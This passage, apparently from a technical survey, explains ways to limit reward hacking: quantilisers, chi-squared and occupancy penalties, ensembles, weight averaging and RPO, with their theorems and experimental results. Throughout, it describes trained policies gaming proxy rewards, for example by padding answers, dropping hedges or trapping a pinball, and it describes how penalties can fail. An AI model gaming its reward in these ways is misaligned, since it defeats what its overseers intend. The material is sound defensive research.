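That condition may be hard to meet in practice. A program that describes a person's behaviour would be very long, so its prior weight would be tiny and the set of models would have to start out enormous. Their predictions would often differ, so the imitator would keep asking. The cubed probability of asking has a finite sum over time, so requests eventually become rare, but the wait could still be impractically long. Nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, because it could leave out the hypothesis that matters.

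Commenters in a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raised a separate objection, that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One argued that reward extrapolates further than behaviour, since a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, and they aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

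*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) changes the agent's beliefs about reward instead of its reference policy. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes averse to untested schemes because it has much to lose. This too is a theory of Bayesian agents, so the doubt about idealised predictors applies to the remedy as much as to the problem.

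## Stricter limits on the policy: quantilisers, chi-squared and occupancy penalties

Several failures of the KL penalty come from the slow growth of the logarithm. Making a hack a million times more likely gives it a log-ratio of only 13.8. Stricter limits act on the probability ratio itself. A quantiliser caps this ratio for every response, while a chi-squared penalty penalises its average. Engineers can also apply a penalty to the states a policy reaches, because small changes in its actions can add up to large changes in where it ends up.

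### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantiliser ranks actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as one that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. It refines satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a ruthless maximiser, since that would easily be good enough. A quantiliser will rarely do so if that action is rare in the trusted distribution.

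Let the reference policy π₀ be the trusted distribution. Go down the ranking from the highest proxy reward, adding up the actions' probabilities under π₀ until the total reaches q. The quantiliser gives each of these actions the probability π₀(a)/q and gives the rest zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability remains. Every action therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q,

where Q is the quantiliser's policy. Now let c(a) be some harm that the proxy leaves out, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

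E_Q[c] ≤ E_π₀[c]/q.

On average, a 0.1-quantiliser does at most ten times as much hidden harm as the reference policy, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

A quantiliser earns at least as much proxy reward as any other policy with this guarantee. If a policy makes an action t times as likely as π₀ does, and all the hidden harm lies in that action, expected harm is t times as high as under π₀. The guarantee must hold wherever the harm lies, so the policy can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as π₀ does. Under that cap, a policy maximises proxy reward by raising the top-ranked actions to the cap and dropping the others, as a quantiliser does.

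In the three-response example from the discussion of the KL penalty, the quantiliser behaves as follows.

| q | Hack's probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With a KL penalty, true reward did not exceed about 0.40 at any β. The quantiliser does much better because it uses only the proxy's ranking of answers. Raising the hack's proxy reward from 5 to 500 would leave every true reward in the table unchanged, whereas the KL optimum would shift almost entirely to the hack unless β rose too. But like the KL penalty, a quantiliser limits how often the policy gives rare good answers.

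Best-of-n obeys the same cap with q = 1/n but achieves a lower average rank. On average, the best of ten responses ranks at the 91st percentile of the reference policy's responses, while a 0.1-quantiliser's response ranks at the 95th. Drawing 1,000 responses and picking one of the best 100 at random comes closer to a true quantiliser. A comment on the forum post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggests a similar approximation, using a language model not trained with reinforcement learning as the safe distribution.

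### Choosing q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the reference policy, then

true reward ≥ E_Q[proxy reward] − k/q.

An engineer who knows k can choose the q that makes the right side largest. In the three-response example, only the hack has a hidden part, −7, so k is 0.007. The best choice is q = 0.3, with a guaranteed true reward of 0.99. But an engineer who believed k was 0.003 would choose q = 0.001, expect a true reward of at least 2, and get −2. Small errors in estimating rare harms can therefore greatly reduce the true reward, and rare harms are the hardest to estimate.

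The guarantee also fails if the proxy leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so they cancel out. If the proxy slightly favours the harmful half, a 0.5-quantiliser takes only harmful actions. Carey proves that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. When it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers.

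*When to use quantilization*, a forum post that uses the same framework, concludes that the unlimited case best describes a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have complex effects far into the future. Quantilising may suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Even there, it improves on imitation only if some fairly common actions score well above average.

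Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies gave mixed results. The quantilisers were networks that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being further to the right, and a standard reinforcement-learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the agent fell over. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely.

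The quantilisers earned more true reward than these agents in all three tasks. However, only the 0.01-quantiliser in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. A shortage of data is one likely reason for the poor results, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games.

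### Repeated decisions and harmful references

MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness of quantilisers. An agent that quantilises each of T decisions separately can make a sequence of actions (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base policy. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps. Each step scores well on the proxy, and an honest person takes it one time in ten for unrelated reasons. The person completes all ten steps once in ten billion attempts, while a 0.1-quantiliser completes them every time.

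The problem disappears if each decision causes harm independently of the others, because the total harm is then still at most 1/q times the reference policy's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a similar independence assumption to extend quantilising to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. The assumption doesn't hold for the fraud, because its harm comes from the combination of steps.

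Quantilising over whole plans restores the original bound but requires a much smaller q. If a task has 20 steps and the reference policy gets each one right half the time, only about one plan in a million succeeds. A quantiliser that reliably succeeds then needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound allows up to a million times the reference policy's harm.

The bound also depends on how safe the reference policy is. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantiliser may cause one as often as once in 10,000 decisions. The risk can be higher when the reference policy is a learned imitator. The imitator described earlier gave a button a probability of one in a thousand, although people almost never pressed it. A 0.01-quantiliser based on this imitator could press it one time in ten.

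One might also cut off the top of the ranking, where the worst hacks probably are. A reply in the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that this can be the best policy if the proxy's accuracy falls fast enough towards the top. In the three-response example, removing the top 0.1% eliminates the hack. But it would also eliminate a rare excellent answer, and an engineer would need to know where the bad region starts.

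### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

The quantiliser's guarantee allows for a proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, get a different kind of guarantee by assuming that the proxy is reasonable where the reference policy normally operates. They describe behaviour by the occupancy measure introduced earlier, scaled to form a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions:

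μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γ^t·1(s_t = s, a_t = a)],

where the last factor is 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. A policy's value, scaled in the same way, is its average reward over this distribution.

A proxy is r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over state–action pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, in ordinary traffic a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys, but a self-driving car trained to maximise average speed may stop and block an on-ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars.

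This definition is far less demanding than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, because the two rewards may differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely goes. In the three-response example, the proxy has a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, despite the hack.

### The lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues measure departure from the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures,

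χ² = E[μ_π(s, a)/μ_π₀(s, a) − 1],

with the average over pairs drawn from the trained policy. Let G be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The gain in true reward, in units of its own standard deviation, is then at least

(1/r)·(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The proof is short. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. The error e = Z̃ − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Under the trained policy, the mean of e is

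Σ (μ_π − μ_π₀)·e = Σ [(μ_π − μ_π₀)/√μ_π₀]·[√μ_π₀·e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation, where χ² = Σ(μ_π − μ_π₀)²/μ_π₀. Since G is r times the true gain plus the mean of e, rearranging gives the bound.

At a correlation of r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.375, so true reward could fall. The bound is zero at χ² = 2.25.

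A worse proxy makes a positive guarantee harder to obtain, even though the factor 1/r grows as the correlation r falls. By the same inequality, G can never exceed √χ². The guarantee is positive only if G exceeds 60% of that maximum when r is 0.8, or about 87% when r is 0.5.

For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy raises the bound above zero. The bound also excludes any policy that visits a state–action pair the reference policy never visits, however good that pair is. Maximising the bound is still safe in principle, because keeping the reference policy always gives a bound of zero.

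### Why chi-squared punishes rare behaviour harder

KL divergence averages d, the log-ratio of a pair's probabilities under the two policies, while chi-squared divergence averages exp(d) − 1. For the hack that became 883 times as likely under a weak KL penalty, d is 6.8 and exp(d) − 1 is 882.

The table compares three policies for the three-response example, all about 1.2 nats from the reference policy. The second has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same χ² divergence from the reference.

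| Policy | χ² | Hack's probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with β = 0.8 | 52 | 23% | 0.00 |
| Highest proxy reward at χ² = 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6% | 0.95 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.0% | 0.97 |

The KL optimum multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Under a chi-squared limit, the factor is zero below some score and grows linearly above it. The quantiliser's factor is constant above its cut-off. A quantiliser's χ² is at most 1/q − 1, so its cap is the strictest of these limits.

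Chi-squared also helps against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, which allow unlimited proxy gains at almost no KL divergence. A chi-squared limit prevents this if the proxy's variance under the reference policy is finite, because the gain is then at most √χ² standard deviations. In the earlier example with a tail of t⁻², the variance is barely infinite. Using ever rarer errors to add 10 to the mean drives the KL divergence towards zero, but χ² stays at about 100. With still heavier tails, χ² would also shrink towards zero.

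### Similar actions, different states

A penalty on actions compares what the trained policy and the reference policy would do in the same state, while an occupancy penalty also compares how often they reach that state. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the small differences accumulated until the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

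In a two-state example based on one of their proofs, an agent starts in a safe state and can slip into a bad state that it never leaves. The reference policy slips with probability 1% at each step and the trained policy with probability 2%. In the safe state, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 nats per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. If the slips are a hundred times rarer and the discount factor is 0.9999, the divergence per step falls a hundredfold, but the share of discounted time in the bad state still rises by about the same amount.

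Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no penalty in a very broad class of action penalties, which includes both KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any scaling of the penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective and lowers true reward. The theorem concerns divergence averaged over steps. In the example, the discounted divergence summed over the whole episode is about 0.13 nats with either discount factor, so a penalty on the total would not vanish. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher showed the same danger in monitoring divergence per token.

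For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, because the whole response counts as one action and the policy does not affect which prompt comes next. Even if each token counts as an action, the two KL divergences are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two penalties generally differ for agents that use tools or hold conversations, because the environment's replies depend on the agent's earlier actions.

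### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

Nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the trained policy's occupancy measure to the reference policy's. They use a discriminator, a network trained to tell which policy a state–action pair came from. Suppose a pair appears 90 times in 1,000 samples from the trained policy and 10 times in 1,000 from the reference policy. The best prediction is that the pair came from the trained policy with probability 0.9. This gives odds of 9 to 1, which equal the ratio of the two occupancy measures. The discriminator's output d̂ estimates the logarithm of these odds.

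Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats the following steps. It collects episodes from both policies, trains the discriminator on them and estimates χ² as the average of exp(d̂) − 1 over the trained policy's samples. It then replaces each proxy reward R̃ with

R̃ − (λ/√χ²)·exp(d̂),

and updates the policy with PPO. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the theorem implies a value of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

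Large ratios make this unstable, because the exponential magnifies every error in d̂. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip the penalty and ignore the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without clipping, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the clipping range ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. The discriminator is still least reliable for states that the reference policy almost never visits, where the penalty matters most, because it has few or no reference samples of them. Clipping also limits the penalty for visiting those states.

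### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, glucose control, a simulated pandemic, a language model and a small grid world. In the glucose task, the proxy weighted the cost of insulin above the patient's health. In the pandemic task, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out some political costs. In the grid world, a robot earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 70 million and the gold reward model had 8 billion.

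The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. For the occupancy penalties, it shows the better of two versions, one that compares states alone and one that compares state–action pairs.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
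| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as action | 7.07 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Training on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its reference policy. In glucose control, action penalties only brought performance back to about the reference level, while occupancy penalties achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have given. The choice between actions and occupancy mattered more there than the choice between KL and chi-squared, and in the pandemic task occupancy KL beat occupancy chi-squared. The grid-world results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the reference policy there was trained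 on the true reward and then had 10% random actions added. Staying close to it therefore provided a good deal of information about the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose each method's coefficient by looking at the true reward, which an engineer with only a proxy cannot do. Their full results are somewhat reassuring, because the best coefficient for the occupancy chi-squared penalty was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation in all four simulated environments. But an engineer would still have had to choose whether to compare state–action pairs or states alone. In the traffic task, that coefficient gave −1.15 with state–action pairs and −42.24 with states alone. A coefficient of 0.2 is right under the theorem when the correlation is 0.98, so the best penalties were weaker than the theorem implies they should be, unless the proxies were that accurate.

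A stronger penalty was not always safer either. In glucose control, raising the coefficient to five times its best value lowered the median from −47.5 to −113.3, well below the reference policy's. According to the theorem, a strong penalty should at worst leave the policy at the reference, so the approximations in training are presumably responsible.

In the language-model experiments, chi-squared's main advantage over KL was its reliability, as its best score was only slightly higher (16.94 against 16.81). Chi-squared improved on the reference policy over a hundredfold range of coefficients, whereas KL did so at only two neighbouring settings, about a factor of three apart. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the reference policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL runs won between 11.9% and 53.8%, a wider range because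 one of them had hacked the reward.

This comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two divergences. The KL penalty was the k3 estimate placed directly in the loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* explains why this form pushes only weakly against newly adopted hacks. The chi-squared penalty was also in the loss, but its push still grows with the ratio. A fairer test would include a KL penalty in the reward.

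### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is looser than it has to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that the correlation allows for a given policy, then train the policy to do as well as possible against it. Fixing the true reward's mean and standard deviation makes no difference to which policy is best. In the same units as before, the worst-case gain is

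r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²).

This result makes intuitive sense if we split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and an unrelated part, with weight √(1 − r²). The first part contributes r·G. The second does the most harm when it is lowest where the policy goes more often than the reference policy. But some of the divergence was needed to gain proxy reward, and the unrelated part cannot reduce the true reward through that share, so we subtract G² from χ².

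With r = 0.8 and G = 0.9, the guarantee rises from 0.375 to 0.458 at χ² = 1, and from −0.375 to −0.352 at χ² = 4. Both bounds are zero at χ² = 2.25. They always have the same sign when G is positive, so the new bound doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy that lacked this guarantee under the old one. But the new bound is tighter, which can change which policy has the largest guaranteed gain. For the policy in the second row of the three-response comparison, the old bound guarantees a gain of 0.97 standard deviations and the new one guarantees 1.41, which is exactly the true gain.

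Liu and colleagues also consider true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and waiting time in traffic. This restriction excludes implausible worst cases and lets engineers see which features the policy is vulnerable to. Across their environments, both versions of their method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO, partly because their method optimises worst-case reward while ORPO optimises a looser bound on it. Their experiments also showed higher average reward and less variation over a large range of correlations, which is more informative for someone who doesn't know r. The engineer still has to choose r, and the guarantee holds only if the true reward is that closely correlated with the proxy.

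### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A chi-squared penalty can also replace KL in methods that train directly on comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one term in DPO. Where DPO expresses a response's reward as β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, uses

β·[π(y)/π₀(y) + log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

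plus a constant. This is the reward for which π would be optimal under a penalty of β times the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence.

The extra term greatly limits how far a policy can move for a given reward, so an error in the learned reward can do much less damage. If one response has the same probability under the trained and reference policies, and another response's reward is higher by 10β, DPO makes the second response 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the new formula makes it about 9 times as likely.

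Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the method can compete with any policy that the reference policy covers well. They measure coverage by the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses from the policy π to be matched. This average equals 1 + χ², and a smaller value means better coverage. The shortfall in true reward grows at most with the square root of this average and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Guarantees for DPO require the reference policy to cover every policy that training might produce, including those that hack the reward, which is rarely realistic.

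The proof assumes that the comparisons are between responses from the reference policy and that the network can represent the ideal solution. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical, so there is less evidence that it helps in practice than there is for ORPO. The coverage condition also limits what the method can learn from a fixed dataset. If the reference policy gives an ideal answer 1% of the time, the coverage number for always giving that answer is 100. If it gives the answer once in a million responses, the number is a million, and the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many comparisons.

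## Distrusting the reward where it is uncertain

A limit on the policy restricts it equally whether the reward model is right or wrong about a new response. Pessimism instead changes the reward, scoring each response by a low estimate that is lower still when there is less evidence.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two unusual responses a probability of one in a thousand. Raters have judged hundreds of answers like the first and liked them, but have never seen anything like the second. A KL penalty discourages the policy equally from adopting either. Pessimism leaves the first response's score almost unchanged and lowers the second's. It can also lower the score of a response the reference policy gives often, if few comparisons cover it.

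The case for pessimism fits in one line. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the proxy reward and u(y) a margin of error such that r̂ and r never differ by more than u. If π̂ is the policy with the highest average of r̂ − u, then for any other policy π

E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π[r] − 2·E_π[u].

The first step holds because r̂ − u never exceeds the true reward, the second because π̂ maximises r̂ − u, and the third because r̂ is at least r − u. So the true reward of π̂ is lower than that of π by at most twice the margin of error on π's responses. Errors on other responses do not weaken this bound, however large they are. If training maximised r̂ alone, the bound would also include the margin on π̂'s responses, and optimisation tends to produce responses where that margin is large.

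Pessimism works only if u is large wherever the proxy badly overrates a response. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate u, and their results depend on how well the estimate meets this condition.

### Ensembles and two pessimistic rules

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see where they disagree. One pessimistic rule takes the minimum of their scores, and another takes the mean minus λ times the variance. The following example uses two responses and λ = 0.5.

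| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Strange answer | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

The mean ranks the strange answer higher because one model scores it too high. Both pessimistic rules rank the plain one higher, and any λ above 0.16 would reverse the ranking. Doubling every score would double the mean but quadruple the variance, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be wrong for another. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this.

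Taking the minimum also requires the reward models to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so one model may score every response to a prompt ten points higher than the other models do, and its score would then never be the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores towards zero.

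### How much ensembles helped against a gold model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of reward models. A gold reward model of 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The main proxies had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training data. Human raters often disagree, so the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in half of the experiments.

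They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Neither pessimistic rule over-optimised, whether or not some labels were flipped, but the mean did when they were. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. Where the single model's gold score had peaked before the end of the run, stopping earlier would have made the gap smaller.

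With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model instead of the ensemble, avoiding over-optimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times larger, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble members' rewards varied for the same response during PPO. With noisy labels, this variance rose about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean reward, but only by about 20% when it also penalised the variance with λ = 0.1. Maximising the mean evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members scored too highly. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Ensembles still helped when each proxy had 1.3 billion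 parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

The set-up probably favours ensembles. Flipping labels at random produces errors unrelated to the content of the responses, and different networks are likely to fit such noise differently. Real raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, which every member of the ensemble can learn.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and asked what should make the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts,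 giving helpful replies and writing factually accurate summaries.

The 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted raters' choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same run scored each other's picks higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that models differing only in their fine-tuning seed share many errors.

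The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five members from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. For best-of-n on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, they averaged the members' scores and used a still larger T5 model as the judge. The chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with different runs, 87.3% with the same run and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. This seems to conflict with the results of Coste and colleagues, but n went no higher than 64 here, or 3.2 nats, so the mean was tested under much weaker optimisation.

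Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from the reference. The judge's scores then fell most often with single reward models and fairly often with ensembles whose members came from one pretraining run. When the members came from different runs, the scores fell only with the smallest reward models. However, this judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on those comparisons, detected more over-optimisation.

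Even the more diverse ensembles let several hacks through:

- For helpful replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped numbers, since a vague statement is hard to get wrong.

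Lists are the most worrying case, because the comparisons show no preference for them. The shared error must have come from something else the models had in common, such as their architecture or the kind of text they were pretrained on.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain these failures by the way ensembles extrapolate. Disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near cases that are hard for the models to separate, but it understates uncertainty far from the training data. Suppose five reward models have each learned that every extra word adds a little reward: 0.009, 0.0095, 0.010, 0.0105 and 0.011. For an answer 1,000 words longer than any in the data, they predict gains of 9 to 11. The minimum rule still adds 9 points for padding. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.25 from the mean gain of 10, and would discourage further padding only beyond 20,000 extra words. The models agree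 because they extrapolate in the same way, and only judgements of such long answers, like those engineers gather when they retrain a reward model, could show that they are wrong.

Building an ensemble from different developers' reward models may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested how often eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored a good response above a hacked one. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but every model was mediocre or worse on at least one type of hack. When the hack removed an answer's hedges, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time and another 40%. An ensemble of those two would usually reward the hack. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of hack, so scale alone does not remove these weaknesses.

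### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Five reward models take five times as much computation and memory as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving a single network three output layers. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this network reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, and it trained in one pass over the data instead of three. But ensemble members that share nearly all their weights probably make nearly all the same errors. This is consistent with a comparison cited by *UMM-RM* (2025), in which members with their own low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the network) protected better against hacking than members with only their own output layers.

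Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, go further and merge the members into one. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average the weights,

θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M.

The merged model then scores every output, so reinforcement learning needs one reward model in memory instead of M. Training the reward models still takes M fine-tuning runs.

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks does not necessarily give another good one. *WARM* relies on an observation called linear mode connectivity: if two networks are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the weights on the straight line between them generally also give a good network. If the two sets of weights are close together, the score from the average weights is nearly the average of the two scores, because the first-order differences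 cancel. Averaging the weights of networks from separate pretraining runs would usually give a bad network, because they may represent the same feature in different neurons.

Weight averaging therefore excludes the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, who note that researchers had tried it only on models from a single pretraining run. WARM makes the reward model more robust with little extra compute, but it only approximates the ensemble's mean reward. It discards the disagreement between members, so it provides no margin u to subtract and is not a form of pessimism.

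### A supervised loss as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, obtain pessimism without any ensemble. In their theoretical algorithm, the policy does as well as it can against an adversary that chooses the reward function:

max over π, min over r of { L(r) + η·(E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)) }.

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when r contradicts the comparisons. E_b[r] is the average reward of a baseline, such as the responses that raters preferred, and η determines how much the adversary gains by lowering the policy's reward relative to the baseline's. Lowering a response's reward raises the loss considerably if many comparisons show that the response is good, but has no effect on the loss if no comparison involves it. The adversary therefore lowers rewards most where there is the least evidence, without anyone having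 to calculate the uncertainty.

Solving for an adversary directly would be impractical for a language model, but the problem simplifies. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the familiar optimum π_r = π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β·log Z. Expressing r through π_r, as DPO does, makes log Z cancel, which leaves

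L(r) − ηβ·E_b[log(π_r(y)/π₀(y))].

The first term is the DPO loss when written in terms of the policy. Minimising the second term makes the baseline's responses more probable, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adding a supervised loss to DPO is therefore equivalent to training against the adversary. The resulting method is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The paper's smallest example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data consists of a single comparison, in which a rater preferred the first to the second. DPO reduces the second response's probability to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the rest between the first response and the third, which nobody has judged. An even split, for example, minimises the loss but earns an expected reward of 0.5, less than the reference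 policy's 0.675. With the supervised term, the policy gives the first response all the probability and earns 1.

RPO's general guarantee, that it can compete with any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well, resembles the one for chi-squared preference optimisation. In experiments with two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, models trained with RPO scored consistently higher than those trained with DPO on two standard chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable, and RPO greatly reduced this known side effect. These results support RPO as a training method, although higher benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of less over-optimisation.

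The supervised term can also hold a policy back. Raters choose the better of two responses, and sometimes both are poor. RPO then trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, even if the policy could already do better.

### When drawing more responses does harm

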